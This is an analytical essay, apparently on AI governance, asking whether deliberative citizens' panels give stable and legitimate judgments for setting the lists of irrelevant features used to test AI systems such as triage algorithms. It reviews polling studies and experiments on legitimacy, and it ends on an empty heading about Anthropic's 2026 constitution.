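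The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law dealt with algorithms used in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. The legislature passed the law in 2024 but, Government Technology reports, delayed enforcing it until the end of June 2026. In the poll, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that build and use these algorithms. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, respectively.

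The lab's description of the event does not include results, so it doesn't show whether anyone's views changed. The Colorado group was also small, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The design could still have detected a large effect, and it would suit a question about features well.

A bill from the Colorado General Assembly already contains something close to a list of irrelevant features. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination names age, disability, race, religion, limited English and veteran status, among other characteristics. The definition covers unlawful differences in "treatment or impact", which could include differences caused by proxies such as postcodes. A deliberative poll could show participants this list and ask what they would add or remove for each kind of decision. They might, for instance, accept limited English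 as relevant to a job as a translator but not to an application for a flat.

Sveinung Arnesen, James Fishkin and colleagues studied verdicts closer to those in an invariance test. Their deliberative poll, which had a control group, covered the use of AI in relocating refugees, placing people in a welfare-to-work programme and deciding on parole. According to Stanford CDDRL, participants became more supportive overall of using AI in these decisions after learning more about them.

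This is better evidence that deliberation can change minds than the healthcare panels provide, but it concerns whether to use AI at all. Someone who comes to accept an algorithm for parole might still want it to ignore a prisoner's neighbourhood, or might have become more supportive because they assumed it would. To find out, the organisers would have to ask about particular features in the same questionnaire, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did in their survey on bail.

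In Brussels, researchers asked a citizens' jury about an imaginary AI system that would ration electricity during a shortage. About 20 residents began, but a large share dropped out despite being paid. The jury met for three eight-hour weekend sessions and spent roughly a third of that time learning. The jurors also wrote short stories about a future in which the system existed, and the organisers illustrated them with an image generator.

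The jurors drew up a ranking of households that should keep their power, a list of values and conditions for putting those values into practice. The ranking is the closest result from these AI panels to a set of relevance judgments, because ranking households means deciding which facts about them matter. However, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, concentrate on how well the method worked, not on which households came first. They think the jury let people without technical expertise contribute what they knew from their own lives and helped them make sense of a complicated subject.

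They also criticise their own format. The organisers set the question in advance, and part of the method came from guidance ethics, an approach that looks for ways to introduce a technology responsibly. Under that approach, the jurors could discuss how the system should ration electricity but not whether AI should be doing it. Pop Stefanija and Heyman also worry that a jury's values and conditions can turn out as generic as the expert guidelines they were meant to improve on.

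The healthcare panels had been reluctant to accept their questions too. People in Maryland asked whether patients could share ventilators, and the Canadian participants wanted more government funding for hospitals. In London, facilitators had to remind participants that extra funding would not solve the problem and discourage them from leaving the decision to doctors. The organisers had good reason to insist on the question, because a hospital with one bed and two patients has to choose. But a city does not have to let AI ration its electricity, and a juror who thinks it shouldn't may have no sincere answer when asked which households the system should favour. Asking jurors first whether they would accept the system at all, and reporting that answer alongside their rankings, would have avoided this problem.

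## Are deliberated judgments more stable?

A hospital would go on using a panel's list of irrelevant features long after the panel had gone home. Suppose the panel voted that age should not decide who gets the last bed when both patients have the same chance of survival. Anyone relying on that vote might ask four questions about its stability:

- Would the same members give the same answer six months later?
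- Would they have given it if the organisers had worded the question differently?
- Would it survive an argument that nobody had raised?
- Would another panel, chosen in the same way, have reached it?

An invariance test depends most on whether another panel would draw up the same list. If not, whether an AI system passes depends on who happened to be on the panel. It matters nearly as much whether members' judgments stay the same when the wording changes, because a tester has to turn each entry into pairs of patient files. If members would ignore age under one description but count it under an equivalent one, the tester can't know which pairs to write.

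The stability of the panel's overall judgment matters for as long as the hospital uses the list. Individual members can change sides without affecting the result if equal numbers move each way. Members should also change their minds when they hear a good new argument, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that changes made for a reason are not a concern. But arbitrary changes cast doubt on both answers, because two incompatible judgments of the same act can't both be right.

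### How often people contradict themselves without deliberation

People contradict themselves fairly often on hard moral questions, even when nothing relevant has changed. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people to choose between kidney patients in the same pairs. In the larger of their two experiments, participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' left and right positions swapped and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The results cover the 52 participants who answered at least half of the questions.

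On three of the six repeated pairs, nearly all participants favoured the same patient, and they went against their own usual choice at most 1 percent of the time. Participants were divided on the other three pairs, where they went against their usual choice 12 to 14 percent of the time. Only five of the 52 participants were consistent on all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. Inconsistency was most common when a participant's other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Boerstler and colleagues accept that some participants may have been indifferent, in which case choosing a different patient each time would not mean that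 their values had changed.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each participant's choices in each session and used it to predict that participant's choice for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80 percent of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73 percent. These figures may make people look somewhat more inconsistent than they are. The models used to compare different people had far more data, because each was fitted to all of a person's sessions together. Even a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule produced session models that agreed on only 89 percent of pairs.

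Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found much the same with another kind of question. They gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and repeated the dilemmas about a week later. On the average dilemma, 14 percent of people switched sides on a seven-point scale, moving by about three and a half points. More than half of the participants switched sides on at least one dilemma.

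Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the questions a third time to test whether people who changed their ratings had thought the matter over and changed their minds for good. People who had changed their rating of a dilemma once were more likely to change it again, whereas lasting changes of mind would have made another change less likely. Only 16 percent of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them.

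People don't seem to hold general rules, such as those that make up a list of irrelevant features, more firmly than their views on particular cases. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared answers to dilemmas with answers to the statements in two standard questionnaires about morality and found that all three were about equally stable.

These arbitrary changes do not simply cancel out when a pollster adds up the answers. If a share p of the population usually rejects a feature, and each person gives the opposite of their usual answer with probability e, then

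share recorded as rejecting = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If 90 percent of respondents usually reject a feature and the error rate e is 8 percent, the poll will record 84 percent rejecting it, and the feature will miss an 85 percent threshold. With an error rate of 1 percent, like that on Boerstler and colleagues' clear pairs, the poll would record 89 percent. On average, arbitrary switching moves the result towards an even split without reversing the majority, but it can keep a feature off a list that requires near-unanimity.

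Opinions about AI are no steadier. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, reanalysed Meta's forums of 2022 and 2023, using a measure called Kendall's tau. It takes two people, notes which of them supports a proposal more strongly, and checks whether the order is the same in a later survey:

tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order.

A tau of 1 means nobody changed places. In the 2023 control group, the median question had a tau of 0.385, so about 31 percent of pairs had swapped. Ties account for some of the swaps, because the researchers had to break them at random. Among forum participants, tau was 0.327 and about 34 percent of pairs had swapped. Tau was lower for participants than for controls on 41 of the 44 questions.

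The extra movement shows that the forum changed some people's minds, but not whether their new opinions were firmer than the old ones. Researchers would have to ask them again later to find out.

### Why changes from day to day prove little

OpenAI reported that many of the ten teams in its 2023 grant programme for developing democratic processes had found that public opinion changed often, "even day-to-day". This is weak evidence that deliberated judgments are unstable, because OpenAI gave no figures and did not explain whether the same people had changed their answers or different people had given different ones. The teams also used very different methods, and several collected votes or written statements without any live discussion.

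Even a precise figure would be hard to interpret without a comparison. If 10 percent of a team's participants had reversed their judgments overnight, that would be no worse than Boerstler and colleagues found among people who had only answered a survey. A team would have to put the same questions to a group that had not deliberated and see which group changed more. It would also have to separate arbitrary changes from changes people made because they had just learned something, which are common in the middle of a deliberation.

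OpenAI wanted a process thorough enough to capture values that rarely change, and sensitive or frequent enough to pick up real changes of view. Participants in the Collective Dialogues project seem to have agreed, since a clause calling for regular updates to the chosen policy won 85 percent support on average.

### What is left after ten months

The best evidence on whether the results of deliberation last comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll that Fishkin's lab helped run in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 523 registered voters discussed immigration, the environment, the economy, health care and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questionnaires. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed both groups until after the November 2020 presidential election and reported the results in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024).

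The study is best known for its one-year follow-up, but that survey covered voting, not policy. The last policy questions came after ten months. The table shows participants' average views on the 26 proposals that had most divided the parties, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
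| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

The two largest shifts had mostly disappeared, with less than a third of the change on immigration and about a sixth of the change on foreign policy remaining. Only the small shift on health care remained almost intact. When Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group over the full ten months, the lasting effects on policy views appeared to "wash out".

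The control group's average views had barely changed during the deliberation. An auditor who wanted only a stable average would have done better to ask them than the participants. However, the parties had spent years coaching their supporters on these subjects, and participants had gone home to an unusually bitter election campaign. Views on who should get a hospital bed would face less organised pressure to revert.

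Participation seemed to have a lasting effect on voting. A year after the weekend, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement, but an effect on engagement is little evidence of whether a particular judgment has lasted.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that the fading does not matter for public consultation, because the purpose is to learn what people think when the issues are fresh and they have heard the competing arguments. A government can treat that as a recommendation even if the participants' memories later fade. This defence is reasonable if forgetting is the cause. If a panel member rejects age as a criterion for good reasons and then forgets the reasons, the hospital has learned nothing new about age. But participants may instead have gone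 along with their group over the weekend and reconsidered at home, and a follow-up questionnaire would not show which happened. Bringing the members back and briefing them again would be a better test.

A later event, on election rules, had longer-lasting effects. In Helena's *America in One Room* follow-up, more than 500 participants answered the questions again about three months after deliberating. Support for letting people with felony convictions vote after leaving prison rose from 50 to 65 percent with deliberation, then fell to 58 percent by the follow-up. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility rose from 49 to 72 percent, then fell to 59 percent. Support for auditing randomly sampled ballots rose from 57 to 64 percent and stayed there.

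On the first two of these proposals, about half of the change remained. The typical change probably lasted less well, because the report describes only policy changes that still differed significantly from the control group's. Partial fading can also change which proposals pass. With a threshold of 60 percent, the proposal on voting after prison would have passed at the end of the deliberation and failed three months later, while a simple majority rule would have given the same result both times.

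Most deliberations have no follow-up, and the chatbot experiment in *DeliberationBench* compared opinions only before and after the conversation. The few follow-ups suggest that deliberation shifts average opinion but that much of the shift fades within months. They report averages, so it is still unknown whether deliberation makes individuals less likely to reverse their judgments. Boerstler and colleagues, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, counted such reversals among people who had not deliberated, but there is no matching figure for people who had.

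### The same question in other words

Moral judgments can depend on the form of the question. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in six studies, with 719 people in all, that changing how they asked could reverse which of two actions people judged more moral. Survey answers about age in triage also depended heavily on how researchers asked.

Most research on the effects of wording gives each version to a different group of people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that this can't accurately measure how large the effect is, so they tested both versions on the same people. A panel's organisers could easily do the same by asking each member in the morning whether age should count and in the afternoon whether the hospital should ignore age, then counting how many gave incompatible answers.

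The deliberative polls on AI did not include such a check. Discussion may well help, because members can ask what a question means and hear how others have understood it. But even after a weekend of discussion, majorities of Meta's Brazilian participants supported both standard and personalised responses, so their answers may still have depended on which proposal they were asked about.

The result of a vote can depend on the order in which organisers put the options to a vote, and there is better evidence on this related problem. Suppose a panel is choosing between three rules: the hospital ignores age, uses it only to break ties, or always counts it. The panel splits into three equal groups.

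| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ignore age | Break ties | Always count |
| B | Break ties | Always count | Ignore age |
| C | Always count | Ignore age | Break ties |

Two-thirds of the panel prefer ignoring age to using it to break ties, two-thirds prefer using it to break ties to always counting it, and two-thirds prefer always counting it to ignoring it. Social choice theorists call this a majority cycle. If the panel votes on two of the rules and then votes between the winner and the third, the rule introduced last always wins. Whoever chooses the order of the votes would in effect decide which rule the AI system has to follow.

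The cycle arises because Group C ranks the compromise last. No cycle can occur if the options lie on a line, from ignoring age to always counting it, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. People who have them can still disagree completely about which rule is best.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2012), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, compared people's rankings before and after deliberative polls and found that the rankings became closer to single-peaked. The change was greater on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. List and colleagues report that growing agreement did not fully explain it.

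Deliberation probably makes a panel's choice between several conditional rules less dependent on the order of voting. This benefit does not extend to a yes-or-no vote on a single feature, because two options cannot form a cycle. It may also be smaller for age than for an obscure procedural feature, since many people have already thought about whether the young should come first. There is no comparable evidence that deliberation protects the panel's choice against a change of wording.

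### An argument nobody raised

Panel members have already heard the main arguments on each side, so an argument they meet later should be less likely to be new to them than to a poll respondent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which a compelling counter-argument led some people to change a moral judgment. Someone who had already heard and rejected that argument would presumably be less likely to change their judgment.

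Nobody seems to have tested this by giving a new argument to people who had deliberated and to people who had not. The closest evidence comes from America in One Room, whose participants spent the next ten months back in ordinary politics, where they would have met plenty of arguments against their new views. Most of those views did not last. But participants were also forgetting what they had learned and were back among friends who had not taken part, so the result can't show that the arguments were responsible.

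Another clue is what moves people during a discussion. Goyal and colleagues studied transcripts from a 2021 event held with 38 American colleges and universities, where 617 people met in 116 small groups. A language model rated 6,232 statements for how far they supported the proposal under discussion, how new they were, and whether the speaker justified them. Groups that heard more supportive statements moved further towards the proposal. The link was stronger when speakers justified their statements, but new ideas made no detectable difference.

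Goyal and colleagues suggest that people were responding to good reasons, but their measure of justification is too crude to establish this. It was based on whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", so a moving story about one patient would score well even if it was a poor guide to policy. The direction of influence is also uncertain, since people whose views were already changing may have said things that reflected the change.

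If well-illustrated arguments do persuade people, a panel that missed one might have voted differently after hearing it. Organisers can reduce this risk by inviting strong advocates for each side and publishing the arguments along with the list. A hospital that later came across a serious argument could then check whether the panel had considered it. The idea that deliberated judgments stand up better to new arguments is plausible but untested.

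### Putting one question to two panels

Organisers rarely pay for a second panel just to see whether it agrees with the first. One exception was a project in February 2019 that put the same questions about AI to citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes the results. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days, with the same facilitators, materials and presentations.

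The jurors had to choose one of three systems for each of four purposes: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding how to deal with people accused of a crime. System A was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions fully. System B was as accurate as an expert and could explain them partly, while system C was more accurate than an expert but could not explain them at all.

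Most jurors preferred accuracy for both medical purposes, with 31 of the 36 choosing system C for strokes and 33 choosing it for kidneys. They were divided on criminal justice, with 15 votes for A, 13 for B and 8 for C. The two juries voted similarly on these three subjects but differed on recruitment.

| Jury | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Coventry | 1 | 14 | 3 |

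The Coventry jury preferred system B for recruitment, but the Manchester jury had no preference. A company that had asked only the Coventry jury would have concluded that the public wants system B.

Some of the difference could be luck. If people in both cities held the same views and jurors voted independently, the two juries' votes for system B would differ this much about 2 percent of the time. Across the four purposes, the chance of at least one such gap is around 7 percent. But the jurors had talked for five days, so their votes weren't independent and the true chance is higher.

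On the other hand, the organisers had made the juries more alike than chance would have. They recruited jurors through advertisements, mostly on a job website, and aimed to match national figures on age, education, other characteristics and comfort with automated decisions. Two panels drawn by lot might have differed more.

The juries show that separate panels can agree when the answer is clear, much as Boerstler and colleagues' participants answered consistently on the clear pairs of patients. The triage panels fit this pattern, agreeing on short-term survival but not on years of life. However, one pair of juries and four questions are too little evidence to tell how often panels disagree in general.

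### How large a panel needs to be

Sampling theory gives a minimum for the risk. Suppose that 60 percent of the population would reject a feature as a reason for giving someone the bed, if everyone had deliberated. A panel of n people drawn at random gives the wrong impression if fewer than half of its members reject the feature. The chance of that is

P(minority rejects) = sum, over every k below n/2, of C(n, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n − k),

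where k is the number of members who reject the feature and C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k people from n. For a panel of 30, the chance is about 10 percent. For a panel of 200, it is about 0.2 percent.

If ten features each divided the population 60 to 40, a panel of 30 would have a 10 percent risk of mistaking the minority view for the majority view on each feature, and would on average get one of the ten wrong. Two such panels would disagree about 18 percent of the time on whether only a minority rejects a given feature.

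These figures assume that members' final answers are independent, but discussion makes them less so. In the transcripts that Goyal and colleagues studied, one more point of average support in a group's statements (on a 0–2 scale) was associated with a 1.6-point shift in the group's opinion (on a 0–10 scale). Even among members who had not spoken about the proposal, the shift was 1.2 points. If a persuasive speaker joins one group and not another, the two groups will tend to end with different opinions even if they started out alike.

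The next table shows the effect of a correlation of 0.05 between the answers of people in the same group. The panel of 30 deliberates as a single group, and the panel of 200 divides into groups of ten.

| Panel | Chance of a misleading minority, independent answers | With a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 people | 10% | about 20% |
| 200 people | 0.2% | about 0.7% |

The smaller panel suffers more because all of its members hear the same speakers. A panel of 200 split into 20 groups has 20 different discussions, and the peculiarities of those discussions partly cancel out. An assembly could get some of this benefit by keeping its members in separate groups until they had voted on each feature.

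A one-shot poll has a large advantage here because its respondents do not influence one another and a large sample is affordable. If 60 percent of the population rejects a feature without deliberating, a random sample of 500 has only a few chances in a million of finding that a minority rejects it. The poll measures something different from the panel, but a second poll would almost certainly produce the same result.

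Larger samples don't make the result easier to reproduce when support for a feature is exactly at the threshold. If a feature needs 85 percent support to make a list and exactly 85 percent of the population would support it, a panel of any size will fall short about half the time. Deliberation makes the result easier to reproduce when it moves opinion away from the threshold, and harder when it moves opinion towards it.

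### Whether discussion exaggerates the differences

Discussion could also magnify chance differences in who is on a panel. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long warned of *group polarization*, in which people who lean the same way discuss a question and end up with a more extreme version of their original view. Sunstein (2000) quotes an account in which members become reluctant to mention information that might contradict the emerging consensus, so the discussion grows increasingly one-sided.

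Suppose the population is evenly divided on whether parents should have priority for the bed. By chance, 18 of the 30 people on one panel favour parents, and 12 of 30 on another. If each panel moves further in the direction it already leaned, the first may end with 24 in favour and the second with 6. Each panel would then report a clear public judgment that contradicts the other's.

Defenders of deliberative polling reply that Sunstein's warning applies to groups of like-minded people, whereas a deliberative poll assigns people to groups at random. Data from 21 such polls, covering 372 small groups and 139 issues, support this reply. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45 percent of cases, and on average they moved slightly towards the middle. The views of members of the same group became slightly more alike.

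Some of that moderation would have happened without discussion. A group that starts with unusually extreme answers tends to give milder ones the second time, because part of the extremity was chance. The control groups in the two Meta forums allow for this. In the 2022 forum, opinions spread further apart on 28 of 71 questions among participants and on two among the controls. In the 2023 forum, they did so on four of 44 questions among participants and on one among the controls.

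Discussion sometimes widened disagreement, but opinions more often drew closer together. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of 80 research papers, about half of which found that deliberation increases polarization and about half that it reduces it. Wider disagreement across a whole forum is different from the process Sunstein describes, in which each group becomes more extreme in the direction it already leaned.

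The evidence on polarization gives organisers a reason to mix people at random and to be wary of a panel of volunteers who may already share an outlook, but it does not suggest that polarization would ruin a well-run panel. On the available evidence, another panel would probably agree about features that nearly everyone accepts or rejects. For disputed features, a hospital would need several hundred participants in many separate groups, and should treat the result from a single jury as provisional.

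### The missing experiment

A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would recruit people who agreed to take part in either a poll or a weekend of deliberation, and randomly assign them to one. Both groups would answer the same questions about whether age, parenthood, income and other features should affect who gets the bed, and answer them again six months later. The researchers would compare how many people in each group had reversed their answers, and how many features had moved on or off the list.

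Each person would answer some questions in two equivalent forms, to test whether wording affects their answers. At the six-month follow-up, half of each group would read a counter-argument before answering, to test the effect of new arguments. The people who deliberated would do so in several panels with no contact between them, so that the researchers could see how often the panels disagreed.

A study testing whether deliberation makes judgments more stable wouldn't have to be enormous. If 14 percent of people polled without deliberating reversed their answer to a question, as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, and deliberation halved that figure, about 300 people in each group would give the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Because members of a discussion group influence one another, the number who deliberate would have to rise to around 430, slightly more than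 the American group in Meta's 2023 forum. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 14 to 10 percent, would take more than a thousand people in each group.

Much of what is needed to test this already exists. Goyal and colleagues describe the assignment of people to Meta's forums as random. Researchers would also need to follow up people who agreed to deliberate but did not turn up, because otherwise the deliberating group would consist of the more committed people, whose opinions might be steadier anyway. Long follow-ups are also practical. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* describes two later surveys of people who had taken part in an event for more than 400 young Americans in July 2024.

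A second round of deliberation would address the ambiguity in America in One Room. After the six-month questionnaire, the researchers could give everyone who had deliberated the original briefing again, have them discuss it in new groups, and repeat the questions. If people who had moved away from their panel's answer returned to it, forgetting would likely explain the change, and the hospital would have good reason to keep the list. If they settled on a different answer, the first one probably depended too much on who was in the room.

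## Are deliberated judgments more legitimate?

Even if every panel produced the same list of irrelevant features every year, a 45-year-old who would have got the hospital bed under a different list could still ask what gave 30 strangers the right to decide. That is a question about *normative legitimacy*, which is whether people have good reason to accept a decision-maker's authority. *Perceived legitimacy* is whether they do accept it, which surveys can measure.

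How much people trust a panel can differ from how much trust it deserves. A company could win people over by describing its panel as representative of the nation when most of the members were technology enthusiasts. A well-run panel could also never gain the trust it deserves because hardly anyone had heard of it.

### Lafont's objection

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont regards giving decisions to mini-publics as a "shortcut" that bypasses most citizens. Applied to the hospital's list, Lafont's reasoning is:

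1. In a democracy, people should be able to see the rules they live under as their own.
2. Most people were not on the panel. They did not hear its evidence or arguments, and they cannot vote its members out.
3. Deliberation changes members' minds, so the panel may reach a conclusion that most people outside it reject.
4. People outside the panel therefore have no particular reason to endorse its list, and accepting it anyway would be blind deference.
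5. A public that defers blindly to a few of its members does not govern itself.

The third premise turns Fishkin's case for deliberation into an objection to it. Deliberation is worthwhile when it changes what people think, but each change makes the panel's views less like those of the public it was drawn from. In the London workshops on intensive care, support for giving priority to patients with the longest life expectancy rose from two people to 12 out of 21. If a hospital had adopted that rule, other Londoners would have been subject to a rule that few of the participants had supported before deliberating.

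Fishkin answers that the panel shows what everyone would think after deliberating. But people who have not deliberated cannot check this for themselves. There may also be no single answer on disputed features, since two panels can reach different conclusions.

Other defenders appeal to trust. Nobody has time to study every public question, so people rely on others to do it. The theorists MacKenzie and Warren argue that members of a mini-public are good candidates for that trust, because the selection process includes people with the interests at stake and their discussions give each interest a fair hearing. This trust is informed if outsiders can find out how the organisers chose the members and who briefed them.

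This reply works well when a panel is nearly unanimous. If 28 of 30 members reject income as a reason for giving someone the bed, an outsider can reasonably expect that they would have rejected it too. But if 16 members vote to ignore parenthood and 14 vote to count it, people like the outsider probably sat on both sides, so the outsider's resemblance to panel members gives them no reason to trust the 16 over the 14.

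A different reply accepts much of the objection and gives the panel a smaller job. The panel publishes its list and its reasons, other people argue about them, and an elected body decides. Voters can then punish the politicians who adopted a bad list. Lafont does not object to panels that inform a wider debate in this way.

It does depend on people paying attention. When a citizens' panel on transport met in Brussels, the 336 people who had accepted an invitation but were not among the 40 selected did not go on to follow its work. A list of triage features would probably attract even less notice from the general public, though organised groups would read it closely, as Germany's federation of senior citizens' organisations did with the law on intensive care. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has concentrated on random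 selection and deliberation at the expense of lasting publics like these groups.

Lafont's objection applies even more strongly to a list written by a developer's staff. Patients did not elect the staff, do not resemble them as a group and usually cannot see their discussions, so accepting their list requires more deference than accepting a panel's. The objection is therefore a good argument against giving a panel the last word, but it gives little reason to prefer the company's list.

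### How people outside a panel react to it

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether Ireland should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. Each then read a fictional account of how the country had decided. The decision always went against the respondent's wishes, because people who get their way tend to accept any procedure. The researchers randomly varied whether a citizens' assembly had advised on the question, whether the final decision followed its advice, and whether parliament or voters in a referendum made the decision.

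*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) reports a similar experiment with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Respondents read invented newspaper articles about how the regional government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, a panel of 50 randomly selected citizens had recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In the others, the government decided without a panel.

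The table shows how much a panel changed people's views, compared with no panel.

| Experiment | What happened to the advice | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland (0–10 scale) | Followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Ireland (0–10 scale) | Overruled | +0.45 | +0.14 |
| Flanders (1–7 scale) | Followed | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| Flanders (1–7 scale) | Rejected | −0.64 | −0.53 |

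Only the Irish figure of 0.14 could easily be due to chance. A panel makes a moderate difference when the government follows its advice. In Ireland, such a panel raised the average fairness rating for a decision by parliament from about 4.8 to 5.7. A referendum had a larger effect than a panel, raising the fairness rating by about 1.5 points and acceptance by 1.2.

The Irish result is more impressive because the decision went against every respondent, so when the government followed the panel's advice, the panel had sided against them too. People still found the decision easier to accept than if no panel had met. Someone who thinks parents should have priority for the bed might likewise be a little more willing to accept a list that rules this out if a panel had recommended it.

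Experiments in Flanders and Ireland produced different results when a government ignored a panel. In Flanders, this was worse than never having convened one, while in Ireland it did no harm. The comparison groups may explain the difference. In the Irish study, Germann and colleagues told all respondents beforehand that the decision could go to a citizens' assembly, so those in the group without one may have felt that the authorities had passed up the chance. Respondents in the Flemish comparison groups read nothing about a panel and had no reason to miss it. The countries, topics and samples also differed, and neither sample was fully representative.

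The risk of a backlash matters because governments often adopt only part of what a panel recommends. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD review of 55 mini-publics, in which about 40% had all their recommendations implemented, 50% had some and 10% had none. When the Flemish government adopted only one of the two measures, support was between 0.15 and 0.32 points lower than without a panel, although the researchers treat this result as exploratory. A developer that accepted a panel's verdict on income but dropped its verdict on parenthood might therefore lose more trust than one that consulted nobody.

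### Why people accept a panel

A survey in Northern Ireland fits the idea that people trust panels because the members are like them. In March 2019, 49 residents spent a day discussing whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom, and researchers later described the event to 1,018 other people. On a scale from 0 to 10, these respondents rated the members 6.1 on average for being like them, and politicians 2.5. Respondents who rated the members one point higher were, on average, 0.57 points more willing to accept the result, even after the researchers allowed for whether respondents favoured staying.

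This was a survey, not an experiment, so the causation could run the other way. People who already approve of citizens' assemblies may be more inclined to see the members as similar to themselves. Pow tested the idea more directly in *Mini-Publics and the Wider Public* by varying how a panel's members were selected. The selection method had no overall effect on perceived legitimacy, though individuals reacted to it differently.

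An experiment with 2,376 people casts further doubt on the idea that deliberation itself gives a panel its authority. Graham (2026), in *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?*, compared six sources of advice across 42 policy issues. Citizens' assemblies made a decision seem more legitimate than taking no advice, but experts and written consultations increased perceived legitimacy more. Stressing that an assembly was deliberative, representative, or both made no noticeable difference. People who disliked a policy rated the process as more legitimate when someone had given advice, but they were no more willing to accept the outcome.

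Polling was the only source of advice that lowered perceived legitimacy. This gives a hospital a reason to choose a panel over a one-shot poll. The same results suggest that patients might accept a list from a committee of doctors at least as readily as one from a panel.

### From governments to companies

All these experiments concern public decisions, and nobody seems to have run an equivalent one on a company. Van Dijk and Lefevere think people see a panel as a sign of whether the government cares about them, and see rejection of its advice as a sign that the government was never sincere. Customers could judge a company the same way. They might also dismiss the exercise as advertising, since a company has something to sell.

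In Ireland, the benefit appeared mainly among people with little trust in politicians. People who distrust AI companies might respond the same way, or they might also distrust any panel that such a company pays for. Irish voters were also unusually familiar with the idea, since about two-thirds had heard of their national Citizens' Assembly. Probably far fewer people know about Meta's forums, and people who have never heard of a panel can't change their opinion of a decision because of it.

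The findings should transfer best to systems people cannot avoid, as in the hospital bed example, because respondents in both experiments judged decisions they would have to live with. In many countries, the hospital is also a public body.

Researchers could test whether people see deliberated judgments as more legitimate by describing a triage system to them and varying who wrote its list (the developer's staff, doctors or a panel), who paid for the panel, and whether the developer adopted the result. If answers varied as much as in Ireland, about 425 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a point on a ten-point scale.

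### Who controls a company's panel

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects that draw on deliberative democracy. In a technical paper on these projects, Malkin and Alnemr ask what each was for, how its organisers designed the deliberation and what resulted. These questions also matter for normative legitimacy, because a sponsor that controls the agenda, the information and the use of the result gives up very little power. The table applies the questions to three exercises described earlier.

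| Exercise | Who chose the questions | Who checked the briefing | Who could refuse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2023 forum | Meta and its partners | An outside advisory committee | Meta |
| Anthropic's 2023 experiment | Participants, with examples from the researchers | There was no balanced briefing | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | OpenAI | There was no briefing | OpenAI |

A company's power to refuse a panel's recommendations attracts most of the criticism, but outsiders can at least see when the company uses it. When OpenAI declined to let its models write political messages tailored to particular audiences, outsiders could compare the decision with what participants had wanted and judge the company's reason. Many people would think OpenAI was right. A company that can refuse recommendations but has to explain its refusals publicly may still be taking the panel seriously.

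Control over the questions is harder to detect. Suppose the developer of the triage system asks a panel about age, parenthood and past conduct, but not about whether the patient has private insurance. The panel cannot reject a feature that nobody mentions, and the published results will show no disagreement with the developer. This risk would be smaller if members could add features, or if a hospital or regulator drew up the first list.

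The briefing raises a similar problem, because the developer may be the only source of some facts. Members who want to know how much the system's verdicts depend on age need results from tests of the system. An outside committee can check that a briefing presents both sides fairly and still miss that the company left out an unfavourable test. The committee would need access to the system as well as the briefing to catch such an omission.

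Reaching more people does not solve these problems. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. That is far more people than any deliberative poll has involved, but they had no part in deciding what Anthropic did with their answers.

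### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

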